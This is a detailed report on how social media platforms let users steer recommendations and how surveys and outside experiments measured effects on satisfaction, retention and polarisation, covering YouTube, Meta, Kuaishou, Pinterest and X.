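YouTube users can press "Not interested" or "Don't recommend channel" on a recommended video, dislike a video, or delete it from their watch history. In 2022 Mozilla, the organisation behind the Firefox browser, tested these controls with 22,722 volunteers, who donated data on 567,880,195 recommended videos. The volunteers installed a browser extension that added a "Stop Recommending" button to each recommendation. When someone pressed it, the extension secretly pressed the YouTube button that Mozilla had randomly assigned to that person.

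Of YouTube's controls, "Don't recommend channel" worked best: it led to recommendations that were least similar to the rejected videos. People in Mozilla's interviews and its survey of 2,757 participants generally found the controls ineffective and said that getting results took sustained effort.

For *How to Train Your YouTube Recommender to Avoid Unwanted Videos* (2024), Liu, Wu and Resnick set up 140 automated accounts in August 2022, of which 139 ran successfully. Each account watched 40 videos on one of four topics: the alt-right, criticism of religion, the American political left or the American political right. It then repeated a single action up to 40 times to try to remove the topic from its recommendations. The researchers recorded the top ten recommendations on the homepage and beside a video, before and after.

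| Repeated action | Average change in the topic's share of the homepage |
|---|---|
| Press "Not interested" | −88% |
| Delete watched videos from the history | −77% |
| Press "Don't recommend channel" | −49% |
| Dislike videos already watched | −45% |
| Watch neutral news instead | −38% |
| Open recommended videos and dislike them | −30% |
| Only refresh the page | +32% |

"Not interested" was clearly the most effective action. Judging by the published percentages, about 57 of 200 homepage recommendations were on the unwanted topic before the button was pressed and 7 afterwards. "Don't recommend channel" was the only other action that significantly reduced all four topics. Almost none of the remaining videos came from a channel the account had rejected, but videos on the topic from other channels still made up 16–24% of the homepage.

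None of the actions had a significant effect on the suggestions beside a video. Liu and colleagues suspect that these suggestions depend mostly on the video that is playing. A person who rejects political videos on the homepage and then opens one will probably see more of them beside it.

The two studies found different buttons most effective, partly because they measured different things. Mozilla measured how closely new recommendations resembled the video someone had just rejected. Blocking a channel does well on this measure because another video from the same channel is likely to resemble the rejected one. Liu and colleagues counted videos on a whole topic. Those videos may come from dozens of channels, so a button that affects only one channel does worse.

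The accounts also behaved in a way few people do. They had watched only 40 videos, all on one subject, and then spent up to 40 turns doing nothing but rejecting that subject. Mozilla's volunteers rejected whatever annoyed them and could still watch similar videos or press YouTube's own buttons, which would make differences between the groups harder to detect. A person with years of viewing history who presses "Not interested" twice a week gives YouTube much weaker evidence than these accounts did.

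So the 88% is best read as what the button can do under favourable conditions. Mozilla's study is a better guide to what people get from the controls in ordinary use, but it makes the effect of each button harder to isolate because many other things could have affected the results. The automated study was also small, with only five accounts for each combination of topic and action. Both studies date from 2022, so YouTube may have changed the buttons since.

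Users' own ratings agreed with Mozilla's findings. Liu and colleagues surveyed American adults who use YouTube, and those who had used the buttons against unwanted videos rated "Don't recommend channel" at 4.1 out of 5 for effectiveness and "Not interested" at 3.4. Perhaps it is easier to notice that a rejected channel has come back than that a topic has become slightly less common.

### Few people use the controls

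About 44% of the people in that survey didn't know about the "Not interested" button, and about 65% didn't know about "Don't recommend channel". More than 80% of those who knew about either button and had received unwanted recommendations had used it, so lack of awareness seems to be a bigger obstacle to using the buttons than lack of interest.

Cunningham and colleagues describe a workshop where most platforms said that only a few percent of their users touch any ranking control other than "follow". Platforms can increase use by making a control easier to find, for example by showing it on every item or prompting people to use it. One platform had raised participation as much as tenfold with such methods. In Mozilla's experiment, people were more than twice as likely to reject a video when the button was plainly visible on it.

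Because so few people change a setting, the company's choice of default decides what most of them get. The best-known figures are for like counts, which are not a ranking control, but the same point applies to ranking controls. According to an internal Meta document from 2021, later quoted in a lawsuit by Massachusetts, only 0.72% of people hid like counts when the counts were visible by default. When Meta hid them by default, 35% left them hidden.

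The second figure also implies that 65% turned the counts back on, although people often cite this result as proof that users accept whatever they are given. If the two groups were alike, about 65% wanted to see the counts enough to change the setting, fewer than 1% wanted to hide them enough to do so, and the remaining 34% or so would have kept either default, which is a large effect for a company to have on its users. The result also suggests that many people will find a setting when they miss something they are used to, but they have less reason to look for a button that removes videos they have never thought of as removable.

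Few people press dislike buttons. Predicting dislikes partly makes up for this, because a model trained on a few people's dislikes can improve everyone's feed. But those few can be as unusual as Facebook's superhiders, so the model may predict what irritates frequent complainers rather than users in general.

### Buttons for reels and instructions in words

Companies have continued to add feedback buttons. In October 2025 Facebook put "Not Interested" on Reels in an update meant to learn people's interests faster (Tubefilter, *Meta's TikTok-ification continues with a new algorithm for Facebook Reels*, 2025). The same update made it simpler to save videos, which Facebook said had increased watch time. Meta evidently sees no conflict between giving people controls and getting them to watch more. There may not be one, since viewers who see fewer bad suggestions have less reason to leave.

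All these buttons require people to see an unwanted post before they can reject it. Mozilla complained that YouTube's controls make people react to recommendations instead of letting them decide in advance what they want. The buttons are also vague. A user who clicks "not interested" can't specify "I like cooking, but no more videos about air fryers" or "nothing about the election until Monday".

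Some workshop participants thought generative AI could let people write such requests in ordinary language. Others objected that the AI would need enough information about each post to apply the request, and that users who won't press a feedback button would have to write whole sentences. Language models have improved greatly since then, which has probably reduced the information problem but won't necessarily make users more willing to write requests.

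Jonathan Stray, who co-wrote the workshop paper, has since taken a different approach with Renée DiResta of Georgetown University. In September 2026, DiResta and Kramer (2026) introduced their tool MySky in *Meet the algorithm you can actually control and understand*. MySky is a feed for the social network Bluesky that lets people see how it ranks their posts and change the ranking. Anyone with a Bluesky account can try it, but those who do will mostly be people who already care how their feeds work, so its popularity with them won't show whether ordinary users would bother to use it.

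### Organised reporting

People can also use a button that lowers a post's ranking to silence someone. Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2019 study which found that Twitter users reported and dismissed posts to benefit themselves, their accounts or a cause. If a platform subtracted points for every report, a few hundred people could bury a newspaper article or a rival's campaign.

Predicting reports separately for each viewer makes it harder for a group to suppress a post by reporting it together. Social Media Today told marketers that on X the penalty lowers a post's ranking only for the viewer concerned. But Antipov writes that, according to comments in X's code, a negative reaction mainly affects recommendations to people who behave similarly, and counts for ranking only if the person came across the post in their home feed. If people open a post through a link shared in a group chat and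 report it, their reports shouldn't have the same effect as reports made from the home feed.

*A Like Is Worth 0.5* points out that coordinated reports could still influence moderation and other systems outside the ranking formula. X did not release the systems that predict whether a post breaks its rules, so outsiders can't check how much coordinated reports affect them.

Other platforms cap or normalise the signals. Suppose 100 members of a group have each reported 50 posts this week, including one by a journalist they dislike, while 10 unconnected people have each reported only a scam. If every report counts as one point, the journalist's post gets 100 points and the scam gets 10. If the platform instead divides the weight of each report by the number of reports that person made, the journalist's post gets 100 / 50 = 2 points and the scam still gets 10.

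A platform can also look at who is complaining. Facebook found in 2022 that negative reactions from a diverse set of people, totaled for each posting account, identified low-quality content. Using this signal improved measures such as "is this high quality" by more than 2% compared with a control group. A coordinated group would struggle to imitate this pattern because its members tend to resemble one another.

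Some platforms have explored giving each user a trust score. A report from a trusted user could immediately lower a post's ranking, while one from an unknown or suspicious user would send the post to a human reviewer. LinkedIn uses reports to decide which posts its reviewers should look at first.

Human review matters most for people who have good reason to report a lot. A simple cap would treat someone who receives and reports 50 abusive replies in a day much like a member of an organised group. Dividing that person's influence by 50 would mean the platform responds least to the users who most need its help.

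## Surveys tested for whether people come back, 2021–2026

By 2021, Meta was using surveys to rank Reels, as well as learning from hides and reports. In *Shedding More Light on How Instagram Works*, Mosseri (2021) wrote that Instagram asked people whether a particular reel was entertaining or funny. He listed four predictions as the most important for ranking Reels: how likely a viewer was to watch a reel to the end, like it, say it was entertaining or funny, and open the page for its soundtrack. For Instagram's main feed he listed five, all about engagement, such as liking a post or tapping the author's profile photo. One likely reason for the difference is that the main feed came mostly from accounts people had chosen to follow, while most reels came from strangers.

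Instagram has kept a question of this kind. Meta's *Instagram Reels Chaining AI system*, updated in November 2025, lists predictions the system makes about viewers. One is how likely a viewer is to press "Interested" if the app shows "Interested" and "Not interested" below a reel. The others are about engagement, such as commenting, resharing or leaving within three seconds.

Companies also wanted to know whether ranking by survey answers brought people back. At the workshop on non-engagement signals, several platforms reported that predictions from at least one of their item-level surveys correlated with long-term retention. Predictions from other surveys had not. The result depended on the question's wording, whether the company counted views or sessions, and the period it examined. In 2024, Cunningham and colleagues knew of no clear public evidence on this question.

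Even the private evidence, as described, was a correlation. People who enjoy an app tend to rate its videos highly and open it often, so high ratings and frequent visits would go together even if ranking by the survey brought nobody back. To test whether such ranking brings people back, a company has to use it for some users and not for others. Meta and Kuaishou have since published results from such tests.

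### Whether a reel matches the viewer's interests

In January 2026 Meta described its User True Interest Survey model, which helps to rank Reels on Facebook. Every day the app asks a random sample of viewers, "To what extent does this video match your interests?", and they answer on a scale from 1 to 5. Meta's research had found that a good match depends on a video's soundtrack, production style and mood as well as its subject.

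Meta collects thousands of answers a day, which is far too few to train a large ranking model, so it trains a small one. It first turns each answer into a yes or a no and corrects for who tends to reply. The small model's inputs include the main ranking model's predictions, such as a 60% chance that a viewer will finish a video and a 1% chance that they will share it. The small model learns which combinations of these predictions go with a good match. Meta also gives it some information about the viewer's behaviour and the video's content.

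The survey score is therefore partly a new way of weighing engagement. It counts as a non-engagement signal because the model predicts a survey answer rather than an action, but much of the information it uses still comes from likes and viewing times.

Meta adds the score as a term in the value function for the final ranking, where it modestly boosts videos with a high predicted match and demotes those with a low one. Meta also uses the score earlier, when the system gathers candidates, to revise its profile of each viewer's interests and find more videos that fit. This earlier use could matter just as much, because the final ranking can't promote a niche video that was never a candidate.

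Meta compared the model with the simple rule it had previously used to guess people's interests. Precision, the share of videos picked as matches that really were, rose from 48.3% with the rule to 63.2% with the model. Recall, the share of all matches that the method found, rose from 45.4% to 66.1%, and overall accuracy rose from 59.5% to 71.5%. If all these figures come from the same set of answers, about 39% of the videos were matches, which gives roughly the following results per 1,000 videos.

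| Method | Videos picked out as matches | Picked out correctly | Matches missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier rule | 369 | 178 | 215 |
| True Interest model | 411 | 260 | 133 |

The 48.3% precision describes only the earlier rule, not how often Facebook's whole recommender matched people's interests, since the recommender also used many other predictions. Picking videos at random would have given a precision of about 39%. Labelling every video "not a match" would have been right about 61% of the time, slightly more often than the rule was.

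The live tests are better evidence that the model improved the feed. Across more than 10 million users, high survey ratings rose by 5.4% and low ratings fell by 6.84%, while total engagement rose by 5.2%. If high ratings are the same as matches and the 5.4% is a relative increase, matches went from about 39% of videos to about 41%. Meta also reports that retention improved wherever it used the model, but doesn't say how much it improved or how long the tests lasted.

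### Asking people whether they will return

A team at Meta had already published a retention figure for a different survey question in October 2025. *Retentive Relevance* (Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) asked people how likely they were to return to the platform "to view more posts like this", with five possible answers from "very unlikely" to "very likely". Most item-level surveys ask about the video someone has just seen. The team wanted to predict whether people would come back, so it asked about their future behaviour instead, relying on a psychological theory that people's intentions are good predictors of what they do.

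The team first tried the question on eight Americans in half-hour interviews and reports that seven of them (87.5%) could reliably tell it apart from questions about interest or time well spent. It then ran three separate surveys on a large, unnamed social media platform in 18 countries between December 2024 and January 2025. The question about returning got 63,708 answers, "To what extent does this video match your interests?" got 58,872, and "Was this video worth your time?" got 76,263. The surveys could cover any recommended video, including skipped ones, which Kuaishou's questionnaire misses.

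Bakhshi and colleagues then tested whether the answers helped predict who would come back the next day, which they defined as watching more than a minimal number of recommended videos. Their starting model used 28 days of each person's history, the person's activity that day, and facts such as their age group and how long they had been on the platform. They then added the answer to one survey question at a time to this model.

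| Information used | Accuracy, all users | AUC, all users | Accuracy, users with little history | AUC, users with little history |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No survey | 78.0% | 0.830 | 73.0% | 0.630 |
| Likely to return | 83.0% | 0.860 | 76.0% | 0.700 |
| Worth your time | 78.0% | 0.828 | 73.2% | 0.632 |
| Matches interests | 78.2% | 0.838 | 73.1% | 0.635 |

AUC is the chance that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen person who came back than to a randomly chosen person who didn't. Random guessing would give an AUC of 0.5.

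Only the question about returning made a statistically significant difference, letting the model classify 50 more people correctly out of every 1,000. Bakhshi and colleagues write that the gains were larger for people with little history, which is true of the AUC, but the gain in accuracy was smaller for them, at 3 percentage points against 5.

This question may have won because people were partly describing their own habits when they answered. Someone who opens the app every morning can truthfully say they are likely to return after watching a mediocre video, and someone about to delete the app may say "unlikely" after a good one. If one viewer answered "very likely" about every video and another always answered "unlikely", their answers would predict very well which of them comes back, but would be useless for deciding which video to show either of them. The prediction test compares different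 people, whereas a ranking system has to compare different videos for the same person.

Answers about intending to return seem to depend partly on the video. They had a correlation of 0.63 with "worth your time" answers and 0.58 with answers about interests. Intention to return correlated more strongly with time well spent for videos about learning or do-it-yourself, and with interest for videos about celebrities and fashion.

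The 2025 version gave incorrect 95% confidence intervals for these correlations, 0.71 to 0.75 for the first and 0.66 to 0.70 for the second. Neither interval contained its estimate. In the version that Bakhshi and colleagues published at a conference in 2026, all four limits are exactly 0.10 lower and the estimates are unchanged. The error doesn't affect the prediction test. The published version keeps the subtitle "Capturing Long-Term User Value" but makes narrower claims. In it, Bakhshi and colleagues acknowledge that next-day predictions and a 14-day experiment can't establish longer-term effects on users.

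### A boost for confident predictions

To use the question in ranking, the team trained a model to predict how each viewer would answer it about each video. They trained the model on "likely" and "unlikely" answers of both strengths, but left out neutral answers because they made the predictions worse.

If p is the predicted chance that the viewer would say they are likely to return, the rule for the final score is:

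- If p is above 0.76, final score = base score + α.
- If p is below 0.38, final score = base score − β · (0.38 − p).
- Otherwise, final score = base score.

Here α is the size of the boost and β is the weight on the demotion. A video with a prediction of 0.80 gets the whole boost, one with 0.50 gets no adjustment, and one with 0.30 loses (0.38 − 0.30) · β, or 0.08β.

Bakhshi and colleagues set the thresholds with the aim that 80% of boosted videos would get favourable answers from viewers and 60% of demoted videos would get unfavourable ones. So as many as two in five demotions could be mistakes. The sliding penalty limits the harm, since a video at 0.37 loses only 0.01β. The boost doesn't slide, so a video at 0.77 gets all of it and one at 0.75 gets none.

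The three invented posts from the start of this report show how much the ranking depends on α. On engagement alone, the political quarrel scored 0.52, the clickbait 0.40 and the how-to article 0.20. Suppose the predictions for them are 0.50, 0.30 and 0.80. The weight β is between 0 and 1, so the clickbait loses less than 0.08 and scores more than 0.32. The article therefore always outranks the clickbait with a boost of 0.20, and never does with a boost of 0.12 or less. To outrank the quarrel, it needs a boost above 0.32. Bakhshi and colleagues don't publish either weight.

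### What changed in fourteen days

The team tested the rule on live users for 14 days. These are some of the changes it reports, with 95% confidence intervals.

| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| Sessions per user | +0.030 ± 0.026 |
| Like rate | +0.169 ± 0.100 |
| Skip rate | −0.188 ± 0.085 |
| Reported content | −1.36 ± 0.11 |
| Negative feedback | −1.527 ± 0.095 |
| "Not interested" presses | −2.6 ± 1.3 |

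The units are unclear because the original table's heading calls the figures percentage changes, while its note and the text call them percentage points. Sessions per user is a count, which can't change by percentage points, so the figures are probably relative changes. If so, users who would have opened the app 10,000 times opened it about 10,003 times. The lower end of the interval is less than one extra visit, and the upper end is between five and six.

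The gain of three in 10,000 is very small, and its interval only just excludes zero. It is still useful on a platform with billions of visits, and Meta would hardly expect one extra term to transform a mature product. The table lists only statistically significant changes, so it doesn't show how many other measures stayed flat. Reports and "not interested" presses fell by much more, and the fall in reports, at least, is much more certain. These falls are also encouraging for users, because a feed that simply made people watch compulsively would have no obvious reason to draw fewer complaints.

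The experiment compared ranking with and without the new signal. It didn't test either of the other two questions in its place, so it doesn't show that asking about returning brings back more people than asking about interests.

In Meta's prediction test, the question about interests did not significantly help identify who would return. But Meta also reports that ranking by almost the same question improved retention on Facebook Reels. These results can both be right, because answers to a question can be a poor way to tell loyal users from occasional ones and still a good way to choose videos. If so, the prediction test is a bad way to choose between survey questions, and Meta should compare them by ranking videos with each one.

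Fourteen days is also a short time. Facebook's demotions of clickbait and ad farms seemed to reduce activity after one month and to increase it after two years. A boost for videos that make people expect to return could do the reverse, increasing activity at first and reducing it once video makers learn to end their clips by promising a part two.

### Kuaishou asks only about satisfaction

Kuaishou's questionnaire asks whether the viewer is satisfied with the video, and offers "uncertain" as a third answer so that people don't have to guess. It doesn't mention returning to the platform. Li and colleagues ran a seven-day test, in two settings on the platform, of a ranking model adjusted with these answers.

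| Measure | First setting | Second setting |
|---|---|---|
| Seven-day retention measure | +0.042% | +0.043% |
| Watch time | +0.563% | +0.456% |
| Satisfied answers | +0.929% | +0.531% |
| Dissatisfied answers | −0.652% | −1.129% |

The retention measure is "7-day Lifetime", which usually means the average number of days a week that someone uses the app. If 1,000 people each use the app five days a week, a 0.042% rise adds about two days of use a week in total. The rise is similar in size to Meta's, though the two companies measure retention differently. It also suggests that a survey question can improve retention slightly without asking about returning.

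Kuaishou uses survey answers only to adjust its main model during training, whereas Meta adds a predicted answer to the ranking score. Kuaishou's final formula therefore has no survey term, even though surveys influence the order of the feed.

*Uncertainty as Remedy* (Shao, Yu and colleagues, July 2026) used Kuaishou's questionnaire mainly to check a model trained on behaviour. Different behaviours often conflict. One video may hold people for a long time but get few likes, while another gets likes from people who leave early. The new model estimates how uncertain its score for each video is, and its training gives more weight to pairs of videos on which the behaviours conflict. Across 3 million samples, the model's uncertainty had a correlation of 0.65 with the gap between the order implied by behaviour and the order implied by questionnaire answers. Behaviour therefore seems to be a better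 guide to satisfaction when its different forms agree.

Adding this method to the model from Li and colleagues made it match the questionnaire answers considerably better. In tests on past data, a standard measure of how often a preferred video comes first rose from 0.485 to 0.531. In a seven-day live test, though, the retention measure rose by only 0.015%. The two tests used different data, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but they suggest that a large gain in predicted satisfaction may not bring many more people back.

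### Surveys about unwanted and low-quality content

Some companies use surveys to find out what people don't want to see. *USM* (2024) describes a personalised survey model that a platform built to limit bad experiences. After the model launched, reports fell by 1.75%, dislikes by 2.57%, and the share of survey answers in which people called content inappropriate by 2.06%.

*USM* also raises the problem that some people answer at random, which matters most when the true answer is nearly always no. Suppose 1,000 people say whether a video was inappropriate, and 100 of them choose yes or no at random. About 50 of those will say yes. If 1% of the other 900 have a real complaint, they add only nine more, so about 85% of the yes answers are random.

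Pinterest, an app for finding and saving pictures, bases its case for surveys on what people would choose on reflection. Its chief executive, Bill Ready, compares engagement ranking to "the car crash we can't look away from", and argues that most people who have just seen a crash would say no if asked whether they wanted to see another. Search Engine Land's *Pinterest shares algorithm insights as it shifts focus to non-engagement signals* reports this argument in its coverage of the "Field Guide to Non-Engagement Signals", which Pinterest produced with UC Berkeley and the Integrity Institute. The guide recommends in-app surveys and independent assessments of quality, and lists better retention among their uses.

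The same organisations worked on the guide and the workshop paper, so the guide isn't a separate body of evidence. Digital Wellness Lab notes that Pinterest organised the workshop.

Pinterest has also asked users to rate images and trained a model to predict the ratings, according to thenote.app's *Improving Quality of Recommended Content through Pinner Surveys*. The model turns each image into a list of numbers and is trained on pairs of images to predict which one people would rate higher. Because it scores visual quality from the image, its output is closer to a quality score than to a prediction of whether a particular user will be satisfied. It can help filter out ugly or spammy pictures, but it doesn't measure whether, for example, the recipe attached to a photograph of a cake works.

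### Whether satisfaction and retention coincide

The results from Meta and Kuaishou can support the hopeful conclusion that people return to apps that satisfy them, so the same ranking can serve both users and companies. By the companies' accounts, using three different survey questions, about interest, satisfaction and returning, improved retention in each case. Complaints or dissatisfied answers fell at the same time. If the surveys had only helped the companies keep people hooked, we would expect complaints or dissatisfied answers to have risen in at least some cases.

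The other possibility is that companies try many questions and keep the ones that correlate with retention. The workshop participants had seen surveys that did not correlate with it, but those surveys are not public. Bakhshi and colleagues designed their question to predict retention and judged it by how well it did. They compare it with two others but don't say how many more Meta had tried.

Chance alone could produce some successes this way. If a company tested ten questions that had no effect on retention, and each test had a 2.5% chance of showing a significant gain by luck, it would have about a 22% chance of at least one apparent success. Luck is a less likely explanation for Kuaishou's results, which were similar in two settings, than for Meta's one barely significant change in sessions.

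Choosing survey questions because they predict return visits can also change what the surveys measure. Ready's car-crash question is about what people want, but Meta's question about returning is about what they expect to do. Someone who regrets spending every evening on an app can honestly answer that they are very likely to return tomorrow. In the model by Kleinberg and colleagues, people keep visiting as long as they gain anything, so a question that predicts visits may not distinguish a user who benefits a lot from one who barely benefits.

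However, companies also seem to keep some questions that don't predict retention. Meta still lists "worth your time" among the things it predicts, although that question didn't help to predict who would return the next day. Facebook also launched its milder demotion of posts that users called bad for the world once the change no longer reduced sessions, and didn't require it to increase them.

The stronger version of that demotion, which did reduce sessions, is the best public evidence that the overlap has limits. It used a survey question about a post's effect on the world, whereas the successful changes used questions about the viewer's own experience. People may well return to a feed that satisfies them, but they have less reason to return because it is better for someone else. To learn how closely even personal satisfaction and retention match, a company would have to choose a question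 before seeing any retention data, rank by it for a year or more, and publish the result even if fewer people came back.

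## What outside experiments found in the adjusted feeds, 2022–2026

Academic researchers can't change the weights in a platform's formula, but they have tested feeds without the company's help. Some copied people's feeds and asked them about each post. Others paid people to switch a setting, or used browser extensions that reorder a feed before the user sees it. They also measured effects that companies rarely report on, such as how a feed changes people's opinion of the other political party.

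### What Twitter's ranking added

*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) compared Twitter's ranked timeline with a chronological one made up of the newest tweets from the accounts each person followed. In February 2023 the researchers used a website for paid online tasks to recruit 806 American users who used Twitter at least a few times a week and followed at least 50 accounts. A browser extension copied the top of each person's ranked timeline, and the researchers collected the chronological version at the same time. Each participant then answered questions about the first ten tweets from each timeline, mixed in random order. More than half took part more than once, which brought the total to 1,730 pairs of timelines.

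The table shows how the ranked tweets differed from the chronological ones. The differences are given in standard deviations, which here measure how much chronological timelines varied from person to person.

| Measure | All tweets | Political tweets only |
|---|---|---|
| Anger the author expressed | +0.47 | +0.75 |
| Anger the reader felt | +0.27 | +0.37 |
| Happiness the reader felt | +0.12 | not significant |
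| Whether the reader wanted tweets like it | +0.06 | −0.18 |

Average anger in the tweets rose from about 0.35 to 0.55 on a scale from 0 to 4. The share of tweets expressing hostility towards the author's political opponents rose from 8.5% to 11.6%. Readers said the ranked tweets made them feel worse about the other political side (by 0.17 standard deviations) and slightly better about their own (by 0.08).

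In the last row of the table, where "yes" counts as 1, "indifferent" as 0 and "no" as −1, people gave the chronological tweets an average of 0.51 and the ranked ones 0.53. By their own account, ranking improved their timelines a little. For political tweets, ranking did worse than chronological order, with the average falling from 0.52 to 0.47, so the overall gain probably came from tweets about other things. Still, people wanted most of what Twitter showed them, and even the political tweets chosen by the ranking got far more "yes" answers than "no" answers.

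This fits Facebook's decision in 2021 to stop counting predicted comments and shares for political posts while still counting them for others.

The sample was skewed, with 77% of participants identifying as Democrats or leaning Democratic and more than half under 35. Readers can also misjudge how angry an author is, so the researchers had the language model GPT-4 answer the questions about the tweets' content, and its answers showed the same overall pattern.

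### Ranking the same tweets by what people wanted

Milli and colleagues then simulated a ranking by stated preference. From each person's roughly 18 different tweets, they kept the ten that the person most wanted to see, breaking ties at random. The new timelines contained more happiness and less anger, sadness and anxiety than Twitter's, and were less partisan and less hostile.

But the simulated timelines became less hostile mainly by dropping attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side were about as common as before, and fewer tweets came from the other side. A left-wing reader who says yes to a tweet mocking Republicans and no to one mocking Democrats gets a more pleasant but more one-sided feed. The simulated timelines did not differ significantly from Twitter's in how they made readers feel about either side.

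A small change to the simulation avoided much of this problem. An average score of about 0.5 means people said yes to at least half of the tweets, so many tweets must have tied for the ten places. When the researchers broke ties in favour of tweets without hostility, the timelines were far less hostile and did not show people more from their own side. A platform could therefore remove much of the hostility without overriding anyone's answers, but it would need to use a classifier to break ties among the posts that people already want.

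The simulation had few tweets to choose from, and Twitter's engagement ranking had picked about half of them. A platform could search many more posts for civil ones from the other side, although people might not want those either.

For an interview study, *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation*, Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia (2026) asked 20 Americans aged 19 to 24 to arrange a news feed for an imagined person, such as a young conservative or a liberal activist. Compared with a feed sorted by total engagement, the participants' feeds put trustworthy sources nearer the top and had a similar mix of left- and right-leaning sources. Participants also considered their own feeds more satisfying.

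This is weak evidence against the worry about echo chambers, because participants were choosing for somebody else while a researcher listened, and from 15 posts the researchers had selected to cover both sides. In the Twitter study, by contrast, people judged tweets from their own timelines and said what they wanted for themselves.

Kim and colleagues interviewed only people whose behaviour conflicted with their stated wishes. In a screening survey, people had one minute to browse eight posts, then distributed ten coins among similar posts to show what they wanted in an ideal feed. People qualified if they had interacted with a low-quality type of post but gave that type one coin or none, and 34 of 38 did. An even split would give each post only 1.25 coins, so people could qualify without strongly objecting to the posts they clicked on.

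Another way to learn what people want is to ask about their values instead of individual posts. *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (Jahanbakhsh et al., 2026) used a list of 19 basic values from psychology, such as caring, achievement and independent thought. A language model classified posts by the values they expressed, and users set how much the feed should favour or avoid each value. The system combined the two to score each post.

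In two experiments, with 141 and 250 people, participants saw their own X feeds in X's order and in an order based on their values, without labels. They could tell which was which, though this was harder when they had adjusted several values at once. Across 188 feeds, the two orders had an average rank correlation of 0.06. They placed the same post first in only about 53% of pairs, so ranking by values would change a feed almost completely. The tests were too short to show whether people would keep using such a feed, which they might find dull even if they recognised their values in it.

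### The 2020 experiments on Facebook and Instagram

Researchers have to change people's feeds to find out how a ranking affects them over months. During the 2020 US election, academics working with Meta did this for consenting Facebook and Instagram users. Guess and colleagues moved some of these users to chronological feeds for three months.

UT Austin's *First Findings Shed Light on Role of Social Media Algorithms* reports that participants with the ranked feed spent 73% more time a day than the average US user, while those with the chronological feed spent 37% more. The chronological group therefore spent about a fifth less time than the ranked group (1.37 / 1.73 ≈ 0.79). Iyer (2023), in *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies*, mistakenly gives this reduction as 73%, which is how much more time the ranked group spent than the average user.

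On Facebook, the chronological feed cut people's exposure to uncivil posts by almost half, but it raised the share of posts from untrustworthy sources by more than two thirds. Untrustworthy content increased on Instagram too.

Facebook's additions to its formula can explain why these changes went in opposite directions. Ranking by predicted comments and shares tends to favour posts that start quarrels, so removing it made the feed more civil. But the ranked feed also demoted clickbait, ad farms and misinformation. A chronological feed sorts posts only by time, so a new false story appears above older accurate ones.

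The demotions may not explain the whole difference. A chronological feed also shows more posts from whoever posts most often, and some untrustworthy pages may post a great deal. Removing only the quality terms, as Facebook did in its long holdout, would help separate the two explanations.

The study's timing also complicates its results. As an emergency measure after the November 2020 vote, Facebook temporarily gave more weight to its secret quality scores for news publishers. For part of the study, the ranked feed may therefore have contained fewer untrustworthy sources than usual, which would make the chronological feed look worse by comparison. The study's best-known finding was that the chronological feed did not significantly change political polarisation, knowledge or other key attitudes. If Facebook's ordinary feed polarised people more than its emergency feed did, the study could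 have missed a benefit of switching to the chronological feed.

The study's random assignment still gives a fair comparison of the feeds people had that autumn. Other experiments also support its finding about attitudes. Iyer describes two related experiments, one that removed reshared posts and one that cut exposure to politically like-minded sources by about a third. Neither measurably changed polarisation. *Untrustworthy Sources on Facebook and Instagram in 2020* (2026) reports that reducing exposure to untrustworthy sources by about 70% had no measurable effects either. But these experiments all took place during the same election, so their results may not hold in an ordinary year.

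Michael Wagner, the professor who monitored the project, called the studies rigorous but said that Meta's control of the agenda had limited the researchers' independence. Researchers who work without the company avoid that problem, but a platform can change its ranking during a study without telling anyone.

### Turning X's ranking on and off

Switching off a ranked feed may also not undo its earlier effects. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues tested this in the summer of 2023 (*The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, 2026). They paid 4,965 American users of X to stay on either the ranked or the chronological feed, assigned at random, for about seven weeks. Before the study, 76% had used the ranked feed and the rest the chronological one.

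Moving people from the ranked feed to the chronological one made no significant difference to their political attitudes, which matches the result on Facebook and Instagram. But people who started on the chronological feed became more conservative on current issues when the researchers moved them to the ranked one.

| People who began on the chronological feed | Kept it | Switched to the ranked feed |
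|---|---|---|
| Used X at least as much as before | 76.8% | 82.1% |
| Considered the investigations of Donald Trump unacceptable | 19.6% | 25.2% |
| Did not have a positive view of Ukraine's president | 33.4% | 40.9% |
| Followed conservative accounts | 8.0% | 11.7% |

Across all the questions on policy and current events, the shift was 0.12 standard deviations. It came mainly from Republicans and independents, while Democrats' views barely changed.

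The accounts people followed help explain why the effect went only one way. X's ranking showed people more posts from political activists, and people who switched to it became more likely to follow conservative activists. Posts from these accounts also appear in the chronological feed. Someone who turns the ranking off after years of using it still follows the accounts it led them to, so their feed may change less than they expect.

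Conservative posts were a minority of the ranked feed, although their share rose from 14.6% to 17.1%. The share of liberal posts rose from 32.0% to 33.0%. The largest change was in posts from news organisations, which fell from 26.7% to 11.3%. Milli and colleagues had found about half as many links in Twitter's ranked timelines as in its chronological ones. This could be part of the reason, since news organisations often post links to their articles.

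Only about 1,200 people began on the chronological feed, and because they had chosen it themselves, they may have differed from other users in ways that made them easier to influence. The experiment also can't show which terms in X's formula caused the political tilt.

Neither switch changed affective polarisation, which is how much more warmly people feel about their own party than about the other. Neither significantly changed well-being.

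### Changing which political posts people see

A more targeted change did affect how people felt about the other party. *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment that used a browser extension to reorder the X feeds of 1,256 Americans in the summer of 2024. A language model checked political posts for eight features, including hostility to the other party, support for undemocratic practices and opposition to cooperation between the parties, and flagged any post with at least four. Flagged posts made up about a tenth of what participants saw.

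The study lasted ten days, and the extension changed feeds on the last seven. One group saw 91% fewer flagged posts than its control group, and afterwards felt 2.1 degrees warmer towards the other party on a scale from 0 to 100. Another group saw 23% more and felt 2.5 degrees colder. Both effects only just reached statistical significance, with 95% confidence intervals of 0.2 to 4.1 and −4.8 to −0.2. The small increase in flagged posts had as large an effect as the drastic cut, which is a little odd, but the intervals are too wide to show that the size of the change didn't matter.

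Participants also answered brief questions while scrolling. Those who saw fewer flagged posts reported about 5 points less anger and 4 points less sadness, again out of 100. These differences had disappeared by the survey after the experiment, so the emotional effect was probably brief. Piccardi and colleagues found no significant change in visits, likes or reposts.

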